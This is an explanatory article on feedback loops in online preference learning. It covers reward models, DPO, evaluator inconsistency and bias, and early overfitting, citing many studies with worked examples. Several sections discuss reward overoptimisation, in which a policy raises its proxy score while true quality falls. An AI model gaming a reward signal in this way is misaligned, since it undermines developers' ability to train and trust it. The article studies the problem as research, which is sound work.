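# Feedback loops in online preference learning: inconsistent evaluators and reward models that overfit early preferences

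## How online preference learning works, and the claim that its errors compound

Online preference learning trains an AI model, usually a language model, on evaluators' choices between its own responses. The model answers a set of prompts, evaluators mark which of two answers they prefer, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next answers to compare. Each pass through this cycle is called a round. An evaluator can be a paid annotator, a chatbot's user, or another AI model that stands in for either.

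Online preference learning is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use RLHF when people can recognise a good result but cannot write a rule for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, where evaluators compared video clips one or two seconds long. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text. It is now one part of a longer training process, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into imitation of example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure.

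People often worry that mistakes in this cycle compound. Evaluators misjudge some early answers, and training on those misjudgements leads to later answers that give evaluators little chance to correct them. Whether this happens depends on the details of each round.

### One round, with one prompt

Suppose a user asks why bread goes stale. The policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, produces two answers. Answer A explains in two plain sentences that the starch recrystallises as the loaf ages. Answer B gives the same explanation as a bulleted list. The evaluator picks B. The prompt, the two answers and this choice, called the label, make up one comparison. The label doesn't record why the evaluator chose B. They may like lists, may have skimmed, or may have been so close to indifferent that they would have picked A an hour later.

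The reward model comes next. This is a second model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers usually build it from a copy of the language model with a new final layer. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

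Here r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The predicted choice depends only on the gap between the scores. With a gap of 0, the formula predicts an even split. With a gap of 1, it predicts that evaluators choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points gives the chance of a win. They also assumed that 10% of choices were random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate, whereas the formula alone implies that evaluators almost never err when the gap is large.

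Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

averaged over all comparisons. Say the reward model starts with A ahead of B by 0.2. It then gives B a 45% chance, and the loss on this comparison is 0.80. The update raises B's score and lowers A's, with a force proportional to the probability that the model had put on the wrong answer, here 0.55. After this comparison and others like it, B might lead by 0.4, which predicts that evaluators pick B 60% of the time and brings the loss down to 0.51. The change also reaches well beyond bread. A reward model has to generalise to be of any use, so bulleted answers to other prompts are likely to gain as well, whether or not the evaluator cared about bullets.

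In the last step of the round the developers train the policy to score well. The usual objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y a response and π the policy. The second term is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy π₀, normally the model as it stood before preference training, and β sets the price. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π/π₀). Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty: it preserves variety, it keeps the text coherent, and it holds the policy to the kind of response on which the reward model's scores are valid.

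This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, so in practice developers approach this policy by reinforcement learning, in many small steps.

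In a simple version of the bread question, the policy can answer only in plain prose or with a list. The reference policy writes prose 80% of the time and a list 20% of the time, and the reward model scores the list 0.4 higher. The share of lists then rises to 27% with β = 1, 65% with β = 0.2, and 93% with β = 0.1. The reward model predicts only that evaluators will choose the list six times in ten, so a weak preference in the labels, real or accidental, can make the policy's answers nearly uniform. When training pushes so hard that the score keeps rising while true quality falls, the result is what *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls overoptimisation.

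### Doing without a reward model, or without training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. They solve the equation above for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so Z cancels when one subtracts their scores, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

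−log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] )

The bread example shows that the two routes agree. If a policy with β = 0.2 has moved from 20% to 65% lists, it implies a score gap of 0.2 × [log(0.65/0.20) − log(0.35/0.80)], which is again 0.4. The policy therefore also acts as a reward model. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that with perfect optimisation both routes end at the same policy. Using DPO therefore doesn't in itself prevent the problems caused by bad labels, because the same accidents enter through the implied scores.

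Best-of-N sampling can produce the same shift in responses as training, without changing the policy's weights. As *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes it, the policy writes N candidate responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The standard formula for the distance between the resulting distribution of responses and the original policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for four candidates and 1.84 for sixteen. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses this distance to measure the degree of optimisation. If 20% of the policy's responses are lists and the reward model always scores a list above plain prose, choosing from four candidates raises the share of lists to 59%, and choosing from sixteen raises it to 97%.

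### Collecting labels once, in rounds, or continually

Developers can run the steps above once, collecting all the comparisons from the starting policy, fitting one reward model and training one policy. Researchers call this one-time data collection "offline RLHF". *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with online RLHF, in which developers adaptively gather more preference data to improve alignment.

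The argument for collecting more comparisons during training is that the reward model learned from the first policy's responses, and each training step moves the policy further from them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited labels on the first policy's responses may not lead to the best policy, because the reward model fits those responses better than the ones the policy now produces. New comparisons from the current policy provide data on the kind of responses the reward model now has to score.

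Online preference learning can follow two schedules, both defined in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). In round-based collection, which the paper calls periodic, developers gather a large batch of comparisons from the latest policy (400 groups of 64 in the paper's set-up), refit the reward model to everything collected so far, and train the policy again. In continual collection, they adjust the reward model and the policy slightly after every 64 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues tried something close to continual collection but recommended batches, because a bug in any one part stopped the whole system, and by the time they identified a careless annotator, some of that person's labels might already have shaped the reward model.

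Developers commonly collect preferences in rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a publicly used chatbot whose developers retrain the reward model as each new batch of preferences comes in. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats RLHF as an ongoing process for this reason.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) catalogues choices that each new round requires. The reward model can learn from all the comparisons to date or only the latest batch. The policy can restart from the original model or carry over from the last round's model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers considered carrying the policy over but decided to restart, because reinforcement learning had narrowed its range. At one point it strongly favoured summaries that opened with a character's name and the word "reflects".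 Wolf and colleagues started from the open question of whether repeated rounds cure overoptimisation, postpone it, or reproduce it in new forms.

### The compounding claim in four premises

The clearest published statement of the pessimistic answer is in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). When reward model and policy learn together, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data and features that it underrates disappear. Errors can then "accumulate and become difficult to correct" once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

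1. Evaluators' errors do not simply average out.
2. The reward model fits some of those errors early, while it has few comparisons to learn from.
3. The policy moves towards what that reward model favours.
4. The next comparisons therefore contain less evidence that could correct the reward model.

Evaluator inconsistency means that the same person judges the same or equivalent material differently on different occasions. The first premise is true if these inconsistencies lean one way, as when a hurried evaluator picks whichever answer looks tidier. If they are independent and favour no particular feature, enough labels will cancel them out, and the premise is false. Ambiguity makes the problem worse. Ziegler and colleagues point out that evaluators often have to weigh different kinds of flaw against each other, and they doubt that averaging more labels resolves all the difficulties this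 causes.

The second premise is that the reward model overfits early, treating accidental patterns in the first, small set of comparisons as preferences. This would be false if the first batch were large enough, or if training kept the reward model from learning such patterns. According to Lambert, the usual precaution is to train on the data only once. That may help against chance patterns, but it does little against a bias that runs through the whole batch, because a reward model that has learned the bias predicts the labels correctly.

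The least doubtful part of the argument is that the policy follows the reward model, since the objective trains it to do so. How far the policy moves varies. At β = 1, the false lead of 0.4 raised the share of lists only from 20% to 27%, which might hardly matter. An error about something the reference policy never writes has no effect, because reweighting a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The premise also fails in practice when the reward model's accurate scores for other features outweigh the mistaken one.

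Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. A label gives the reward model information about lists only if the comparison is a mixed pair, in which one response has a list and the other does not. When both responses come from a policy that writes lists 20% of the time, 32% of pairs are mixed. When the policy writes lists 93% of the time, only 13% of pairs are mixed, and the premise holds. But at 65% lists, 46% of pairs are mixed, so there is more relevant evidence than at the start. For a behaviour that starts out rare, the premise is false until the behaviour becomes dominant.

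The premise also fails when developers draw some responses from sources other than the current policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) mixes the current policy's summaries with those of the initial policy, human-written references and other baselines. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers gave evaluators several snapshots of the policy at once because they were concerned that training reduces the variety of the data. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) observes that without such measures, variety depends on the policy's own randomness.

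*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that optimising the policy can help correct the reward model. A policy that maximises reward produces responses that the current reward model overrates, and the reward model can learn most from these hard examples. This view and the claim that errors compound can both be right. An overrated response exposes the error if an evaluator compares it with a response that lacks the flaw and prefers that one. If both responses share the flaw, the label doesn't reveal it. Whether the error is corrected therefore depends in large part on how quickly the policy stops producing responses without the flaw.

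Whether the error persists also depends on how it began. If lists took an early lead purely by chance, new mixed pairs will tend to erase it, so the argument needs the fourth premise to explain why those pairs do not arrive. But if evaluators mistakenly favour lists, new mixed pairs will repeat the mistake, and the error can survive even where the fourth premise is false.

### Persistence and amplification

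"Accumulate" and "difficult to correct" describe different outcomes. An error that accumulates is amplified, meaning it grows in later rounds, while one that is difficult to correct may only persist through them. Suppose evaluators are indifferent between lists and prose, so the correct score gap is 0 and the first round's estimate of 0.4 is all error. If the gap is still about 0.4 after three more rounds, the error has persisted. If it has grown to 0.6 and then 0.9, the error has been amplified. If it is shrinking towards 0, the error is being corrected, even if slowly.

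A claim that errors compound should specify whether the reward model's error or the policy's behaviour is growing, because the behaviour can grow while the reward model gets no worse. In an example where the reward gap in favour of lists stays at 0.4 and β stays at 0.2, every round ends at 65% lists if training restarts from the original policy each time. If each round instead starts from the last policy and also uses it as the new reference, it applies the same reweighting again, and the share of lists rises from 65% to 93% to 99%.

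By themselves, the four premises support only the claim that the reward model's error persists. A shortage of corrective evidence leaves a mistaken score in place but doesn't raise it. For the error to grow, the greater supply of lists must also lead to more labels in favour of lists, for instance because evaluators see so many that they come to expect them.

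## Random error, bias and drift in evaluators' judgements

Averaging over many labels cancels out random error in evaluators' judgements, such as picking the bulleted answer about stale bread in the morning and the plain one in the afternoon. It does not remove bias, which is error in one direction. Even a perfectly consistent evaluator can be biased.

Two evaluators can also label a comparison differently without either being wrong, because one wants a quick answer and the other wants the chemistry explained. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, point out that this makes it hard to check evaluators against an expert, since a careful evaluator with unusual tastes looks like a careless one. They propose giving each evaluator some comparisons twice, because careless evaluators will contradict themselves more often than careful ones, whatever their tastes. The check doesn't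 detect bias, though, since someone who always favours the longer answer will choose it both times.

Standards can also drift, so that the same evaluator judges by different criteria in later rounds. If an evaluator becomes stricter about everything, scores out of 100 fall, but comparisons stay the same because both responses are judged more harshly. But if evaluators tire of bulleted lists by the fourth round, their new labels contradict their old ones, and a reward model trained on all the rounds together averages the two standards. Evaluators might also drift towards whatever they have been told they like. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes how psychologists secretly swapped the faces that people had chosen and found that the false choices carried over into later ones. If evaluators drifted towards the policy's own habits in this way, an early error could grow. Separating drift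 from random error requires repeating the test over several rounds, because a single repeat can't show whether the changes run in one direction.

### What random flips cost

Suppose evaluators who read carefully would choose one response with probability p, and each label then flips with probability ε, independently of everything else. The share of labels for that response becomes

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

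With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this gives 0.68. The response still wins most comparisons, as it would for any flip rate below one half. The reward model learns the right order, but with a score gap of 0.75 instead of the 1.39 that clean labels would have given.

Flips increase the number of labels needed, because they shrink the distance from an even split by a factor of 1 − 2ε, and the number needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of that distance. For near-even pairs, the number therefore rises by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 2.8 when ε is 0.2. At that rate, if careful readers split 55 to 45, it takes about 1,100 labels instead of 400 to put the lead two standard errors away from an even split. If they split 80 to 20, it takes 27 instead of 7, which is still a small number. The labels can come from different comparisons as long as they bear on the same question, such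 as whether people like lists.

Liu and colleagues describe the same process as an evaluator who reads carefully on a share η of comparisons and guesses at random on the rest. Half the guesses are right, so a flip rate of 0.2 describes someone who guesses on 40% of comparisons. They cite reports of noise above 20% in many preference datasets. They also found that most comparisons in three of the four datasets they examined showed only a vague preference between the two responses, so the problematic near-even case is common.

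Wu tested the effect of flips on real reward models by randomly swapping labels in Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy on untouched comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap shrank faster, halving at about 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at about 33% for one with 2 billion. The formula predicts that the gap for near-even pairs halves at 25%.

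The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly vanished, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. This matters because people err most on close pairs. But the test is harsher than ordinary uncertainty, since it reversed every label in the chosen group, and an evaluator who guesses is wrong only half the time. Random errors can also leave a reward model favouring longer responses, an effect the formula misses. When 30% of labels were swapped at random, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

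### How often evaluators repeat a judgement

Developers rarely ask the same person to judge the same output twice, so direct measurements of how often evaluators change their judgements are scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own chat histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

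If every participant had a definite preference and flips were independent, the chance of giving the same label twice would be (1 − ε)² + ε². A repeat rate of 68% then implies a flip rate, ε, of 0.2. The factor by which errors multiply the number of labels needed simplifies to 1/(2a − 1), where a is the repeat rate. Slight preferences would need 5.8 times as many labels as they would without errors, and strong preferences 2.1 times as many. These figures are rough because ten people is a very small sample, some of them may have changed their minds for good reasons, and a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change.

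People are much more consistent on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating changed by more than one point. This may be partly because rating similarity is closer to describing the responses than to stating a preference.

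Agreement between different people varies just as widely:

- Nine annotators who rated 300 responses for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) produced scores with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967.
- In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human judges of research ideas gave exactly the same verdict only 44.0% of the time, yet avoided opposite verdicts 90.0% of the time. Most of their disagreements involved one person calling a tie.
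- Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset 56.1% of the time, where a coin would manage 50%. The dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time.

The research-idea figures show that agreement depends heavily on the form of the question. An evaluator who would prefer to call a tie but has to choose gives a nearly random label. None of these figures separates carelessness from differing values, and high agreement can come from a shared bias.

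Evaluators may also be only weakly committed to their choices. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses. After four of each person's twenty comparisons, the study presented the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants raised no objection in 91% of these cases. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet. This is weaker evidence of unreliable labels than it may seem, because the swap came after the choice, so the label itself would have been correct, and because 40% of participants showed some sign of having noticed. But it does suggest that asking evaluators to justify their choices is a poor way to catch wrong labels.

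### When more labels confirm the mistake

Bias can reverse the measured preference between two answers, whereas random guessing at the same rate only weakens it. Suppose careful readers prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time, and evaluators are in a hurry on 30% of comparisons. If hurried evaluators guess, the shorter answer gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 57% of the labels and is still preferred overall. If they take length as a sign of thoroughness and pick the longer answer, the shorter one gets only 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so the labels favour the longer answer.

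After 100 labels the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the 58% preference for the longer answer could still be due to chance. After 10,000 labels the margin is about one point, and the data strongly support a preference that careful readers don't have. A reward model that fits these labels scores the longer answer 0.32 higher. Testing the model on held-back labels from the same evaluators won't reveal the bias, because those labels share it. A confident tone or a reassuring phrase could bias evaluators in the same way as length.

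Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, estimated how much a document's length affects experts' judgements. They asked 51 practising lawyers to assess legal documents that a language model had written to three levels of quality. In direct comparisons, the lawyers picked the document from the higher level 66.9% of the time, and an individual lawyer matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. Because the better documents also tended to be longer, the researchers regenerated the weaker document in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and asked returning lawyers to choose again. About 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better document was associated with length.

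That estimate assumes that the better document gains exactly as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter. Yang and colleagues also warn against treating the whole effect as bias, since careful legal work covers more exceptions and may need more words. The same problem arises with reward models, because when length and quality usually go together, the labels alone can't show which one evaluators were responding to.

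Replacing people with AI models can reduce random error but leave bias in place or add to it. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two model judges gave identical verdicts 82.0% of the time, far more often than two humans did. But when the researchers reversed the order of the ideas shown to one of the judges, Claude Opus 4.8, its judgements of significance and clarity stayed the same only 72% to 76% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic evaluators chose answers that drew on the user's personal history considerably more often than users did. With ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other answer in 41.9%. A policy trained on labels from such evaluators would learn to personalise more than its users want, even if developers collected many more labels.

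### Whether there was a preference to report

Calling a label wrong assumes that the evaluator had a preference and misreported it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators often had no preference to report. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A constructed preference, a term from the psychologist Paul Slovic, is one a person assembles on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. It carries some information about what they value, but a different wording of the question might have produced a different answer.

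Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent judgements in two datasets of human ratings, both on 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from their own conversations, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a typical evaluator's scores. By this definition, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

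Both rates depend a good deal on which pairs one counts. In an appendix, applying the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs gives a rate of 54.9%. However, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same response to the same prompt. In the rest, the responses differed, so different scores may have been reasonable.

The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. By the appendix's classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings were cases in which the evaluator correctly scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. The other three pairs made the same request in different words, so they give a better measure of inconsistency. In those pairs, 29% of evaluators' ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

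Two of those three pairs show that the amount of inconsistency alone doesn't determine whether errors average out. In the pair about how to look for weaknesses in an app, 22% of evaluators changed their ratings by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but these changes almost cancelled out, and the average ratings were 48.2 and 49.3. In the pair about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% changed their ratings by more than 30 points, and one evaluator went from 100 to 0. Here the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted the group's average as well as individual ratings. Asking more people would have measured that shift more precisely but wouldn't have removed it.

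To explain the inconsistencies, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 in which the same person had given the same response from the same model scores at least 15 points apart. In the best-known example, the user writes "Hello" and the model offers to help. One evaluator scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

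The sample contains only inconsistent cases, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, which follows fairly directly from the criteria.

### The lean towards permissive ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues' most direct evidence of bias comes from harm ratings. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms evaluator by dividing how much the evaluator's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by how much they varied among randomly chosen prompts. The less consistent half of the evaluators was more permissive, rating prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half did. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating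 was −0.65.

This is weaker evidence of error than it first appears. Prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so variation within a theme may reflect careful distinctions. An evaluator who gives the top score to everything on a theme counts as both consistent and strict, which could produce part of the correlation. The data also don't establish that the stricter ratings are right, since the permissive evaluators may just have different values.

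The choice of evaluators can change the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent evaluators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation described in their appendix, they repeatedly drew five evaluators and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. Seventeen flips would be 18.6% of only about 91 prompts, so the reported figure may combine the two counts. Some of the flips probably come from replacing one group of people with another, since restricting the pool to the less consistent evaluators also changed verdicts. The researchers leave open whether filtering or weighting evaluators would improve a reward model.

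They also discuss six alternative views. One, which the standard approach assumes, is that inconsistencies are small deviations that average out at scale. They answer that some are systematic, and the reactor prompts support this, though with few examples. Another view is that evaluators were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks. In their models, age, politics, education and similar traits explained almost none of it, so developers couldn't easily screen for it when recruiting. Whatever their cause, errors average out only if they don't tend in one direction.

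A more technical objection is that richer statistical models, with separate terms for each evaluator and item, could account for the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that an uninformative answer needs different treatment from one that holds only under a particular wording. They answer the complaint that repeated questions cost too much by saying that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They concede that human preference data may become less important as developers train on tasks with checkable answers, and that it is still unclear how common these problems are and how they affect finished models.

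Rates of inconsistency in ratings probably overstate the inconsistency of comparison labels, which limits how far these rates apply to online preference learning. PRISM and PluriHarms scores are ratings of single items, and an evaluator who scores everything 20 points lower on a bad day might still make all the same choices between pairs. Yang and colleagues found that lawyers' direct comparisons matched the intended order of quality 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% when lawyers scored each document separately against a list of criteria.

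### Simulated evaluators

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often test learning methods on simulated evaluators. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely reused set of these evaluators, which compare two short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour. Because the task has a known true reward, the researchers can compute the correct label and then alter it in a controlled way. *B-Pref* defines five departures from a perfect evaluator and tests them one at a time.

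| Simulated evaluator | How it departs from perfect labels | Setting in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses the better clip with a probability that depends on the gap in reward | k = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip | γ = 0.9 |
| Skip | Gives no label when both clips are poor | Threshold above 0 |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the rewards are close | Threshold above 0 |
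| Mistake | Flips the correct label at random | ε = 0.1 |

The stochastic and myopic evaluators come from one formula, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(k · [R₁ − R₂]), where R = Σ γ^(H−t) r(t)

Here r(t) is the true reward at step t and H is the length of the clip. An evaluator with a very large k always picks the better clip, and one with k = 0 guesses. When γ is 1, every step counts equally. When γ is 0.9, a step ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as the last one.

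The stochastic and mistake evaluators make random errors. The mistake evaluator errs equally often on obvious and close pairs, while the stochastic one errs mostly on close pairs, which is nearer to what *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured in people. The myopic evaluator is biased because it reliably favours a robot that finishes well after a bad start. Skipping and declaring ties aren't really errors, and on the harder task of making a four-legged robot walk, Lee and colleagues found that both could be more useful than perfect forced choices.

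None of the five evaluators changes its standards over time or prefers an irrelevant feature such as length, so results obtained with them provide little evidence about the kinds of bias most likely to affect a chatbot. Robotics researchers still use them. *RIME* (2024) adopted the same definitions, and Kim and Choi's *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) used B-Pref noise to test a method for training robots to suit different users. With 12 simulated users, the noise lowered the method's satisfaction score from 0.514 to 0.386 in one of four settings, and the scores in the other three rose slightly.

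Lee and colleagues, however, found that the two learning methods they tested often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistake evaluators. By the formula for random flips, a 10% error rate should multiply the number of labels needed for near-even pairs by only about 1.6. But that formula assumes that learning averages the labels, and a neural network trained on few comparisons can fit the individual flips instead.

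## How a reward model overfits its first comparisons

Evaluators with no bias can mislead a reward model that learns from only a few of their choices. Suppose evaluators are indifferent between a bulleted answer and a plain one, and developers collect three comparisons of the two. Each choice is effectively a coin flip, so one of the answers will win all three with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or one in four, and the labels will look unanimous.

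### Why the score gap becomes infinite

Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation, which chooses the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If the bulleted answer wins k of n comparisons, the best-fitting score gap is

log(k / (n − k))

When the plain answer loses every comparison, n − k is zero and the best-fitting gap is infinite. Any finite gap gives the plain answer some chance of winning, so a larger gap always fits the labels better. With three losses out of three, the total loss falls from 0.94 at a gap of 1 to 0.38 at a gap of 2 and 0.05 at a gap of 4.

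Training stops while the gap is still finite, but even a small gap is enough to distort the policy. With β = 0.2 and a reference policy that writes lists 20% of the time, a gap of 2 leaves about one plain answer in 5,500. A two-to-one split gives a gap of 0.69, which still raises the share of lists to 89%. Three comparisons can't split evenly, so they can't produce the correct gap of 0.

The chance that an irrelevant feature wins or loses every comparison falls quickly with the number of mixed pairs, where only one answer has the feature. It is 6% with five pairs and 0.2% with ten. But a reward model learns about many features at once, and some of them are rare. If 200 irrelevant features each appear in three mixed pairs, about 50 of them will win or lose every time. A first batch of 50,000 comparisons could be enough to show whether people like lists, yet include only a few pairs in which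 just one answer opens with a joke.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example of this imbalance. Three responses have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting reward model scores it infinitely far above the first, and a policy that fully maximises the score will always choose it. This is a worst case, and it doesn't show how often the error occurs with real datasets. If the proportions of each kind of comparison stay fixed, the estimates converge on the true scores as the dataset grows.

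The second premise, that the reward model fits chance patterns in its early comparisons, easily holds for features that few comparisons test. For common features, whether it holds depends more on how developers train the model.

### What repeated passes memorise

A real reward model generalises from one response to another instead of keeping a separate score for each. It can also memorise individual comparisons, and repeated passes over the data make this more likely.

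Suppose careful readers would always prefer the plain answer, but 20 of 100 labels flip at random. The reward model first learns the general preference, scoring the plain answer 1.39 higher, which predicts that it wins 80% of the time. The loss is then 0.22 on each correct label and 1.61 on each wrong one, so the 20 wrong labels account for 64% of the total. Each wrong label also pulls on the weights four times as hard as a correct one, but there are four times as many correct labels, so their pulls on the general preference cancel out. The model can reduce the loss further only by memorising which answer won in individual comparisons, using peculiarities such as an unusual phrase.

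Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, relabelled by a gold reward model, a larger model that stands in for human evaluators. The loss on held-back comparisons started to rise after one or two passes through the data. *Command A* (2025), a technical report from the AI company Cohere, describes heavy memorisation and a collapse in the reward model's performance on a second pass. The limit on passes varies, though. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* trained reward models for five passes, and they still reached 60% to 75% accuracy on validation data.

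Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much a reward model memorises each comparison. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM, and did the same with a second dataset, Community. For each comparison, they took the average probability the model gave to the evaluator's choice when the comparison was in the training data, and subtracted the average when it was held out. For most comparisons, the probability was high either way. In PRISM, the comparisons with the largest differences often had very short preferred answers, sometimes a single word, even though the model generally scored longer answers higher.

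The reward model had thus memorised the exceptions while still applying the rule. The memorised exceptions help little with the new responses that a policy produces in later rounds, so the model scores those responses by the rule. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that reward models relied on incidental features of how each dataset was built, such as which of PRISM's 21 chatbots had written a response.

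When the evaluator strongly preferred one answer, the reward model fitted the comparison more closely in training but predicted it little better when it was held out. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the model lowers its loss by widening gaps on easy comparisons, which would be a milder form of the infinite-gap problem. Their training loss for PRISM used preference strength, which may have contributed to this pattern, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the reward model had no direct access to preference strength. These findings are associations, and each held-out estimate is based on only five training runs.

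A reward model may also learn wrong labels as a pattern more easily than it would if labels were flipped independently. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that disagreement is typically higher on complex or ambiguous prompts. When errors cluster on one type of prompt, the reward model can learn a more general pattern instead of memorizing each error.

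### Overoptimisation and reward models that are too simple

Early overfitting can happen before the policy has changed, whereas overoptimisation happens while the policy trains. Held-back comparisons from the first policy can expose early overfitting, because the reward model does worse on them than on its training data. A reward model can pass this test and still be vulnerable to overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size on the same data, varying only the random seeds. On summarisation and helpfulness, the models' accuracy on held-back comparisons had a standard deviation of under one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs, each choosing the best of 16 responses, picked different ones more than half the time.

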